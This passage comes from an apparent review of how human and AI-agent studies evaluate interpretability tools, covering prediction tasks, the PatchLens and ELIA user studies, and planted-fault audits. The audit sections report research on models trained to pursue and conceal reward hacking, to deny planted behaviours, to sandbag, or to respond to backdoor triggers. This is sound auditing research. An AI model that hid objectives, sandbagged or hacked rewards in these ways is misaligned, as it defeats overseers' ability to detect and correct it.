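*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task to test whether larger models have more understandable units. They might, because a network with more units may not need to pack several concepts into one unit, and a network trained on more data may come to use the same concepts as people. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, and the researchers kept the 76,000 answers that passed their quality checks.

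With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, although most differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable. Training on 400 million images rather than about one million made no clear difference. The largest model had 89 million parameters, far fewer than the language models researchers now study, so size could still have an effect in much larger models.

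Another result from the same experiment matters more for anyone who reads feature pages. For two of the models, the researchers kept the reference images but took the test photographs from slightly less extreme parts of each unit's range, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder version. The 80% therefore describes how well people recognise a unit's extremes. People would probably have had the same difficulty with the Space Shuttle feature, which responds more weakly to "shuttled" and Star Trek.

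Zimmermann and colleagues published the participants' answers so that others could develop automatic measures of how understandable a unit is. They estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Testing every feature of a large SAE this way would be too expensive.

### ELIA: adding a written explanation to the display

Tools for language models often display heatmaps and circuit diagrams that are harder to read than a row of photographs. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tried to make these displays easier to understand by having a second AI model explain each one in plain language. Their tool, ELIA, has three pages. One shows how much each word of the prompt influenced the output, one places the prompt on a map of task types such as translation, and one traces a circuit of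 features through the layers.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices averaged 95%, people with intermediate experience of language models 98%, and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

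The study can't support this, because nobody used ELIA without the written explanations. The questions may have been easy. Novices averaged 95% on nine questions, or less than half a question wrong, so experts had hardly any room to do better. With only 18 participants, a correlation also has to reach nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context, which ordinary users of a website can't do.

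A better experiment would randomly assign half the participants to see the displays without the written explanations. It could also include some items whose written explanation is wrong. ELIA automatically checks the claims in each explanation against the data behind the display. In the paper's tests, between 87% and 100% of claims passed, depending on the type of display. For one kind of heatmap, 9 of 68 claims failed. A participant who read only the text would have believed those nine claims, while one who could read the heatmap might have noticed the problem. The study's nine questions didn't distinguish between these participants.

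The students rated the heatmap page lower than the other two pages, and its median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5. Many also found the main circuit diagram overwhelming. These complaints are useful to a designer, and the lack of a comparison group matters less here because every student had used all three pages.

### PatchLens: 61 people and two ways to learn about a language model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a comparison group. PatchLens is a web page that lets people without a technical background apply two research techniques to a language model with 70 billion parameters.

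The first technique is the logit lens. A language model normally converts the activations of its last layer into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, so each layer's activations appear as the tokens they come closest to. PatchLens arranges these tokens in a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. The grid only approximates the model's computation. A token that ranks first in a middle layer may have no effect on the final answer, and the model may use information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

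The second technique, activation patching, tests whether an activation affects the answer. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The user drags one cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the Colosseum grid, and the model reruns the Colosseum sentence with that activation replaced. If it now answers "Paris", the activation was enough to change the answer. This doesn't show that the model stores the fact only there, or that the same cell would matter for another pair of landmarks.

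The control was a strong alternative, Transformer Explainer, an interactive page that uses the small model GPT-2 to teach how a language model's parts fit together. Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in how it works, and randomly assigned them to one of the two tools. After exclusions, 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users remained. After using their assigned tool, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions and rated how well they could explain nine topics.

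| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −2.78 to 0.34 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 | −0.33 to 0.65 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 | Not reported |
| Mental demand, out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 | Not reported on this scale |

PatchLens users got 1.22 fewer questions right on average than Transformer Explainer users. The interval includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that Transformer Explainer taught people more. It doesn't establish that the tools are equally good either. To claim equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say one question, and then obtain an interval that lies entirely within one question of zero. This interval extends to a PatchLens deficit of nearly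 three questions. It rules out a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question.

The experiment was too small to be conclusive, because it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more. The detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so reliably detecting a difference of 1.22 questions would take about (2.20/1.22)² ≈ 3.3 times as many people, or roughly 200.

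Random assignment also left the groups unequal in some respects, as it often does in studies of this size. For example, people in the Transformer Explainer group were noticeably more interested in learning about AI. Adjusting for the imbalances barely changed the result, but other changes to the analysis had a larger effect. One question asked about the model's "weights", a word that PatchLens's tutorial doesn't use, and dropping that question reduced the gap to 0.91. Including the six people the researchers had excluded, most of them for gaming the entry questionnaire, reduced it to 0.54. Transformer Explainer stayed ahead in every version.

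To be fair to both groups, the questions covered only what both tools could teach, mainly how a chatbot produces text. One asked what the number means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The correct answer is that the number is generated text like the rest of the sentence. No question asked participants to interpret a cell in the grid or predict the result of a patch, so someone could have become good at both without scoring any higher. The study also had no test beforehand and no group without a tool, so the scores don't show how much either tool taught. Most participants used generative AI several times a week and may have already known some of the answers.

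The difference in behaviour is much clearer. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, but it may come from the tutorial and interface rather than the techniques. PatchLens's tutorial repeatedly suggested that people try their own prompts, and its grid stays empty until someone runs a prompt. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its users never ran another.

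Lincroft and colleagues think that people explore when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask. The participants' prompts fit this explanation, since many were new versions of the tutorial's examples. Encouragingly, one participant designed a small experiment after seeing a tutorial prompt whose pattern contradicted the facts. The participant wrote that cats are made up of small mice and left the model to complete the sentence about dogs. The study didn't record what participants concluded from their prompts, so it can't show whether the experiments improved their mental models.

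PatchLens users also found the session slightly less mentally demanding, but about a third of them mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Transformer Explainer users more often mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge (45%, compared with 9% of PatchLens users). These percentages come from codes on which the two coders initially had poor agreement (an alpha of 0.47) before they settled their differences by discussion. One PatchLens user spent a long time on patching and said, "I don't think I got it to work". Researchers treat a patch that leaves the answer unchanged as an ordinary result, but a beginner can't easily tell it from a mistake.

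### Feeling that one understands

PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users answered 67%, but PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher. If the difference in knowledge is real, a designer who collected only the ratings would have missed it and might have slightly preferred PatchLens.

Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52, but the ratings didn't show which tool's users knew more. They were less informative about particular topics, partly because fifteen people gave all nine topics the same rating.

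The paper also compares ratings with scores directly, after converting a rating of 3 out of 5 to 50%. On this scale, PatchLens users overrated themselves on six of the nine topics and Transformer Explainer users on only one. The researchers relate this to the overconfidence that Kaur and colleagues found among data scientists. But the conversion is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and a person who ticks "3" isn't predicting that she will get half the questions right. The comparison is suggestive at best, and it is also uncertain whether the groups differed in knowledge.

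Psychologists have a more direct way to test whether people understand something as well as they feel they do. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less for knowledge of facts or procedures, so participants weren't just becoming more modest about everything.

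The illusion was stronger for devices when more of their parts were visible. People seem to mistake what they can see or work out while looking at a device for something they know. This is a concern for designers of interpretability tools, which are meant to make hidden parts visible. A user may feel that she understands a circuit because its diagram is on her screen, and notice how little she remembers only after she closes it.

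In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied whether an explanation tool gives users the illusion of understanding a model. Participants without a technical background used SHAP explanations of individual predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. In both a supervised study with 40 people and an online study with 107, participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. SHAP explanations may encourage the illusion because each is easy to follow by itself, but users have to infer the general pattern themselves.

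The PatchLens experiment didn't test this, because participants rated the nine topics only once, after the quiz, when any drop had already happened. They had also only chosen between written answers, which exposes fewer gaps in understanding than producing an explanation. A follow-up could ask people to rate their understanding of a patch, explain in writing why it changed the answer, and then rate their understanding again. Bisra and colleagues found that explaining also helps people learn, so this exercise should come after any test of what the tool taught them.

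### Do quiz and prediction scores measure research use?

An interpretability researcher could fairly say that none of these tasks resembles her work. She decides which unit to examine, forms a hypothesis, designs an input to test it and may spend weeks on the result, rather than choosing between two photographs that someone else picked. A tool could be excellent for this work and still not help a crowd worker who has a few seconds per question. Borowski and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their task can't show whether feature visualizations help with other uses, such as comparing networks.

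Zimmermann and colleagues reply, in the 2023 paper, that the two-photograph task closely mirrors how people apply interpretability in practice. It does mirror one step, in which researchers look at the images that activate a unit most and infer what it responds to. Later steps depend on that inference, so researchers who can't say which of two photographs will activate a unit probably shouldn't use it to build a circuit. Borowski and colleagues' second experiment also supports the reply, because people familiar with such networks did no better than others. But that experiment had only 23 participants, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for experts.

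The reply is more convincing for low scores than for high ones. A sharp drop in accuracy on slightly less extreme photographs is a reason for caution for any researcher who relies on top examples, however she uses them. A score of 92% on the easiest version is much weaker grounds for confidence, because research rarely consists of telling the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least.

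It also works better for prediction tasks than for quizzes. The PatchLens quiz tested general knowledge of chatbots, and a researcher could know all 13 answers without being able to interpret a patch. Writing one's own prompts is closer to research, but the experiment recorded only that people did it. Conversely, people can succeed at a practical task without understanding, as one of Labarta and colleagues' participants did.

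Researchers could test the objection by giving the same people a prediction task and a longer investigation with a known answer. If the people who predict better also investigate better, short prediction tasks would be a good substitute for long studies. None of these experiments made that comparison.

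## Audits with a planted fault

Planting a fault is the surest way to give an investigation a known answer. In a planted-fault audit, the experimenters give a model a defect or a hidden behaviour. Auditors who don't know what it is search for it with a given set of tools, and the experimenters compare the auditors' reports with what they planted. Kaur and colleagues did this on a small scale when they altered ages in census data, and the SemanticLens sessions also used known faults.

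### Uplift and false alarms

A tool's contribution to an audit is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

For this to be a fair comparison, both groups of auditors need the same models, the same time and the same other tools.

Even a large uplift can come from a useless tool. An auditor who reports a fault in every model will catch every faulty one, and a tool full of suspicious-looking output may push people in that direction. Experimenters therefore need to include clean models and count how often auditors report a fault in those. Suppose a company audits 1,000 models, of which 50 are faulty, and a tool has these effects:

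| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models in which auditors find the fault | 40% (20 of 50) | 60% (30 of 50) |
| Clean models in which auditors report a fault | 10% (95 of 950) | 30% (285 of 950) |
| Share of all reports that are right | 17% | 10% |

The uplift is 20 percentage points, but the false alarm rate has also risen by 20 points. The tool has made the auditors more willing to report a fault, and about nine in ten of their reports are now wrong.

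The clean models should also get some harmless extra training. If the experimenters retrain only the faulty models, an auditor could identify them by noticing the retraining, without knowing what is wrong with them.

### Would people approve a faulty dog classifier?

Early studies of this kind used image classifiers and heat maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to the prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

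A normal model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three kinds of heat map in the study, while a model that had learned from wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1. Participants overwhelmingly based their decision on the predictions, and a person can see that a beagle labelled as a Chihuahua is wrong without a heat map. Participants also rejected the model because of its wrong labels when the experimenters reset its top layer or showed it breeds it had never learned. In a separate test without participants, the maps for mislabelled training images looked much the same whether the model had learned the right label or the wrong one, so they would have been little help in finding the fault.

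The heat maps helped more with another fault. The experimenters trained one model on photographs whose backgrounds, such as a bamboo forest or a canyon, revealed the answer. Most participants noticed that the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. Yet the median ratings were only 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. They had apparently read the map correctly without concluding that they should reject the model.

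Every participant in that study saw heat maps, so it couldn't measure how much the heat maps helped. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control condition with predictions only. They also warned a randomly chosen group of participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal, meaning something in the picture that tends to appear with the right answer but has nothing to do with it. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 30 were researchers in the field.

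To make sure that the planting had worked, the experimenters added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty only if this moved more than 85% of the images to the class that went with the signal, and as normal only if it moved fewer than 10%. The paper reports median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5, not the share of people who found the fault:

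| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, and that only concept scores led people with a warning to reject the faulty model. The first conclusion is a little harsh, because even without a warning, heat maps and concept scores each lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point, to 3, and did not change the normal model's. Still, a participant could choose 3, the midpoint of the scale, out of vague unease.

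The conclusion about concept scores looks weaker when the normal model is considered too. The warning lowered the faulty model's median rating from 3 to 2, but it also lowered the normal model's from 4 to 3. The gap between them stayed the same, so the warning may only have made people more suspicious in general. Among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the normal model's rating but not the faulty model's. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though, and one-point differences between them can hide much of the variation in the ratings.

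Users probably need a warning about the planted fault for concept scores to help them find it. The user collects examples of a concept, such as a text tag in the corner of an image, and the software measures how sensitive the model's output is to that concept. A user who hasn't thought of the tag won't test for it.

The heat maps also produced false alarms. In a test on dog photographs with a planted tag, the researchers compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the simplest kind of map, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. A user who read such a map correctly could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on the tag.

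### Twelve planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify what was wrong with a model, rather than only approve or reject it. They planted 12 triggers in an image classifier by altering a small part of its training data. For example, they pasted a smiley emoji onto a few training pictures and labelled those pictures "bullfrog". Afterwards, the classifier classified 95.8% of test pictures containing the emoji as bullfrogs. Four triggers were small pasted images like this one, four were textures, such as wood grain, applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects already present in some photographs.

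The tools in the study produce pictures meant to show what makes the classifier choose a given label. Participants used these pictures to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each of nine tools had its own group of 100 participants, and another 100 saw the output of all nine.

None of the nine tools led participants to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none generally helped them identify the texture triggers. The group that saw the output of all nine tools did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. Pictures made for internal neurons were less useful than pictures made for the output label, apparently because the neuron pictures often showed things unrelated to the trigger.

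Every group saw a tool's pictures, so the results don't show how much any tool helped compared with having none. The study had no clean models, so every question had a trigger to find. Participants only had to recognise the trigger, whereas a real auditor would have to think of it. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real bugs, because training a trigger into a model creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label.

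The success rates were measured on tools and classifiers from 2023 and earlier, so they are poor predictors of how well people would do with an SAE on a current language model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), describes the best-known audit of a language model by people. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective called reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the teams detected the objective.

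This is evidence that people can uncover a model's hidden objective. It doesn't show which tool was responsible, because the success rate of three in four has no baseline. Teams in such a game can combine interpretability tools with searches of the training data and conversation with the model. A team might find a strange document in the data, form the right suspicion and then look up an SAE feature that matches it. The team would list the SAE in its report, although it could have reached the same answer without it.

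Giving the teams different access doesn't solve the problem when there are only four of them. If a team with neither the SAE nor the training data fails, the cause could be the lack of either one, the team's skill, or chance. For example, if two teams have a certain tool and three of the four succeed, there is a one in two chance that the team that fails is one without the tool, even if the tool is useless. If three teams have the tool, that chance is one in four.

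To isolate one tool's effect, experimenters would have to randomly assign many similar teams to toolkits that differ only in whether they include that tool. Working out what led a particular team to the right idea is a separate problem. A dated log of the team's hypotheses and the evidence for each would help, because experimenters could see what was on the screen when the team first had the idea.

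Human audits are hard to repeat because auditors who have learned the answer can't search for it again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that talking to the models wasn't enough to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. But a failure without internal access doesn't show which kind of access would have worked.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent doesn't remember previous audits, so experimenters can use it repeatedly. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to test 13 sets of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and made four versions of the model for each. They trained some versions on sample conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train each version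 not to confess. The stronger method also penalised confessions.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each combination of target model and tools, for a total of 11,648 audits.

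| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate | Uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | −4.6 |
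| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Five others read or alter its activations, and their value depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. On models that had learned it from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any of the four types of model.

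SAEs did help with particular behaviours. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. However, two of the tools that don't look inside the model raised this to 15.

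Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence without improving the audits. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs with the plain version of the text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. The honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

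The scoring rule is lenient. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without looking at the model, so the results are meaningful only if the agent doesn't have the list. Because nine wrong guesses aren't penalised and every model had a planted behaviour, the benchmark measures uplift but not false alarms. This omission matters for a tool like honesty steering, which produces false confessions.

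### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that the models had picked up in ordinary training. The researchers ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, had an AI investigator pick out anything odd, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt.

In one case, a user's program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number below max and adds min to it. For the inputs 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

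Each such experiment yields a claim that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. The researchers called a claim true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. They then gave another AI agent the conversation and the claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. This resembles the counterfactual test that Hase and Bansal gave to students, but with an agent answering. The false claims were ideas that the investigator had considered worth testing, so an agent that believed everything would do badly, which makes the design better than AuditBench's in this respect.

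Some agents were given only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations: an SAE, a model that describes activations in words, or a model that answers questions about them. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it still held after another AI system searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The result is more convincing because some of the researchers helped create two of the three tools.

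The tools changed the agents' answers, but they misled the agents about as much as they helped. Their output usually included both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, without connecting the two. The output of the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the true claims. For example, an agent that reads about variable names and a wrong range still has to guess that one produced the other.

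The study excluded steering and other interventions, since an agent that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The findings are therefore not evidence against such interventions, which Labarta and colleagues' participants trusted most.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

One objection to these audits is that planted behaviours are unlike natural ones, so a tool that finds them may be useless for behaviours that arise naturally. This is plausible because retraining a model on one narrow thing leaves traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. If a model has learned to conceal a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active although nobody has mentioned them. In the randomNum case, no active concept looks out of place, because the cause is in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why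 the same kinds of tools helped in earlier audits but not in theirs.

AuditBench supports part of the objection, because the same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some models than in others. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If the method of planting matters this much, an uplift measured on one kind of planted model can't be assumed to hold even for another kind.

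The comparison with natural behaviour is less clear, because the August experiments also changed the task. In an audit, the agent has to come up with the right hypothesis, and a feature about regulation can help it do so. Karvonen and colleagues gave their agents a hypothesis and asked whether it was true. A tool could be good for forming hypotheses but poor for judging them, whether or not anyone had planted the behaviour. The researchers are sceptical of this possibility. They looked at four published cases in which the tool that describes activations had suggested a cause, and in each case a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are not many, though, and an AuditBench-style search on natural behaviours would be a better test.

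Planted faults also aren't easier to find in every way. The AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviour, which most natural quirks don't require. The objection that planted faults are easier also weakens the evidence from successful audits more than the evidence from failed ones. If a tool can't find a planted fault that has left clear traces, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler natural one.

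### Can agents stand in for people?

Agents are useful for screening tools before anyone recruits participants. If several capable agents get nothing from a tool's output, its designers should at least ask what a person would see in it that the agents missed. An agent's success shows that the output contains enough information for some reader to reach the right answer.

An AI agent's result with a tool doesn't show that a person would get the same result. The AuditBench agent received SAE features as text, after another language model had removed those that didn't fit together, whereas a person using SAEfarer can explore a whole feature page. People may also notice things that agents miss. When Casper and colleagues had an AI model answer their multiple-choice questions, people did better. That model was older and much weaker than today's, but neither of the 2026 papers also gave its audits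 or claims to people, so we don't yet know how closely today's agents resemble human auditors.

Some of the agents' mistakes look like ones people make, such as ignoring a useful tool, chasing false leads and having the right evidence without understanding it. People might make these mistakes for different reasons, such as tiredness or a confusing layout, and would then need a different remedy. An agent's uplift can suggest what to look for in a study of human mental models, but it can't replace one.

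Even with human auditors, a success rate shows only how often the final answers matched the planted fault. To learn what the auditors believed, researchers would need to record their predictions, and they would also have to decide what counts as a match. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly peppy during a conversation. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy, and the audit counted as a failure. A person who wrote "sycophancy" might have misunderstood the model, or might have understood it and used the word more loosely than the judge did.

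## Surveys and sorting tasks that compare what groups mean by a term

Groups can differ in how they use a word, just as an auditor and a judge can differ over "sycophancy". Interpretability researchers and data scientists both talk about features, but a data scientist usually means a column in a table. Anyone who compares the mental models of two such groups without checking their vocabulary can mistake a difference in usage for a difference in understanding, or miss a real disagreement because both groups use the same word.

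### Getting people to use a concept instead of defining it

Asking people to define a term isn't a very reliable way to learn what they mean by it. Many people use a word competently without being able to define it, and others recite a textbook definition that they don't follow in practice. An alternative from linguistics is the elicitation study, which Favela and Machery (2023) adapted for scientists in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. Participants apply the term to cases, and researchers infer what they mean by it from their answers. Each scenario has two versions that differ in only one respect. For example, if people call a direction in a network a feature only when the examples that activate it most strongly share a theme, then a shared theme is part of what they mean by "feature".

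In card sorting, participants put cards into piles that belong together and explain each pile, so researchers don't have to guess in advance which differences matter. In the best-known example, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students, as experts, and eight undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how similar the solutions would be. The undergraduates tended to sort by surface content, putting problems about inclined planes in one pile and problems about springs in another. The PhD students sorted by physical principle, so a problem with a plane and a problem with a spring could go together if conservation of energy solved both.

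Sixteen people is a small sample, and a sorting task shows what people find most important under a particular instruction, not everything they know. The undergraduates might have been able to name the right principle if asked. But the instruction was about solutions, so their choice to sort by surface content is still informative.

Interpretability researchers could run a similar test with feature pages. A beginner might sort the "plant" feature from the ConceptViz demonstration with gardening and the Space Shuttle feature with astronomy. Someone more experienced might group the two features together because both also respond to a word used in an unrelated sense, such as "plant" meaning a factory.

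A concept map shows how people think things are related. Participants write down terms, draw lines between them and label each line, for example "the classifier *uses* the feature" or "the SAE *finds* the feature". A map could reveal that someone has confused the SAE with the network it was trained on. But people choose different terms and phrase the links differently, so researchers have to code the maps and check how well the coders agree.

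In a repertory grid, a method from the psychologist George Kelly, the researcher presents three items and asks how two are alike but different from the third. Someone who sees features for the Space Shuttle, nuclear weapons and football scores might answer that the first two concern technology. "Technology versus not technology" then becomes a scale on which the participant rates every item, and the researcher repeats the question with other sets of three. The grid can uncover distinctions the researcher hadn't thought of, but participants end up with different scales.

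The simplest way to compare groups is to have everyone rate how similar each pair of items is. Researchers can also calculate similarity from the other tasks. In a card sort, the similarity of two items is the share of participants who put them in the same pile. In a repertory grid, it is how closely a participant's ratings of the two items match.

### Comparing two groups, step by step

Suppose that interpretability researchers and data scientists compare the terms "feature", "input variable", "neuron" and "concept", rating each of the six pairs from 1 (unrelated in meaning) to 7 (the same). Each group's average ratings can be arranged in a matrix with a row and a column for each term. Every average would appear twice in its matrix, because the order of the terms in a pair doesn't matter. The table below therefore combines two invented matrices, with the interpretability researchers' averages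 above the diagonal and the data scientists' below it.

| | Feature | Input variable | Neuron | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature** | – | 2.8 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| **Input variable** | 6.6 | – | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| **Neuron** | 2.4 | 2.2 | – | 3.6 |
| **Concept** | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 | – |

The next step is to rank the six pairs from most to least similar for each group. Ranks are better than raw ratings because one group may rate every pair higher regardless of what the terms mean to them.

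| Pair | Rank, interpretability researchers | Rank, data scientists | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and concept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature and neuron | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron and concept | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Feature and input variable | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Input variable and concept | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Input variable and neuron | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | | 28 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the total into a measure of agreement. With no ties,

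ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs. Here it is 1 − (6 × 28)/(6 × 35) = 0.2. A value of 1 means that the groups put the pairs in the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

A correlation of 0.2 is low, but it doesn't show that the groups mean different things. If interpretability researchers disagree just as much among themselves, they have no shared concept for the data scientists to differ from. One way to check is to split each group randomly in half, average the ratings in each half and compare all four halves. Suppose the first half of each group ranks the pairs as in the table, while the other interpretability researchers swap ranks 3 and 4, and the other data scientists swap 2 with 3 and 5 with 6.

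| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers, one half with the other | 0.94 |
| Data scientists, one half with the other | 0.89 |
| Between groups, four comparisons of halves | 0.20, 0.14, 0.49 and 0.37 (average 0.30) |

Agreement within each group is about 0.9 and agreement between them is about 0.3, which suggests that the groups use at least one of the terms differently. Comparing halves with halves is fairer than comparing halves with whole groups, because an average over more people is less noisy. A real study would repeat the split many times in case one split was unusual.

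Six pairs are too few for a real study, since a single swap of neighbouring ranks in one half raised the correlation between groups from 0.20 to 0.49. Twelve terms would give 66 pairs and a more stable result. Twenty terms would give 190 pairs, more than most people would rate carefully, so a card sort is more practical at that size.

The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't work here because it assumes the pairs are independent, but three of the six include "feature". Instead, researchers could randomly reassign people to the two groups thousands of times and calculate the gap between within-group and between-group agreement each time. If the shuffled groups rarely produce a gap as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

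The choice of items can determine the result. Without "input variable", only three pairs would remain. Both groups rank these in the same order, so the correlation would be 1, and the researchers might conclude that everyone means the same thing by "feature".

A low correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks if the items are words. The data scientists may understand perfectly well what an SAE finds and just not call it a feature. Replacing the words with short descriptions or examples would help to separate vocabulary from understanding. (One of the matrices can even come from a network, by measuring how similar its activations are for each pair of items, which is useful when domain experts judge a network's concepts.)

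### What biologists mean by "gene"

Philosophers and historians of biology had long argued that different fields think of genes differently, and that this affects both the research and how outsiders interpret it. *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes* (Stotz, Griffiths and Knight, 2004) tested such claims with a questionnaire for biologists at the University of Sydney.

A 1999 draft, Stotz's *Questionnaire*, asked respondents for their age, degrees and field (genetics, development, ecology, microbiology and others). The first five questions of the next part asked them to mark every answer they agreed with and then choose the best one. This can reveal differences in emphasis, since two biologists might both accept that a gene is a particular stretch of DNA and that it is whatever accounts for an inherited trait, yet disagree about which description is better. The two descriptions correspond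 roughly to what philosophers call Gene-D, a molecular resource that has no fixed effect on the organism by itself, and Gene-P, which they identify by its effect, as in "a gene for blue eyes".

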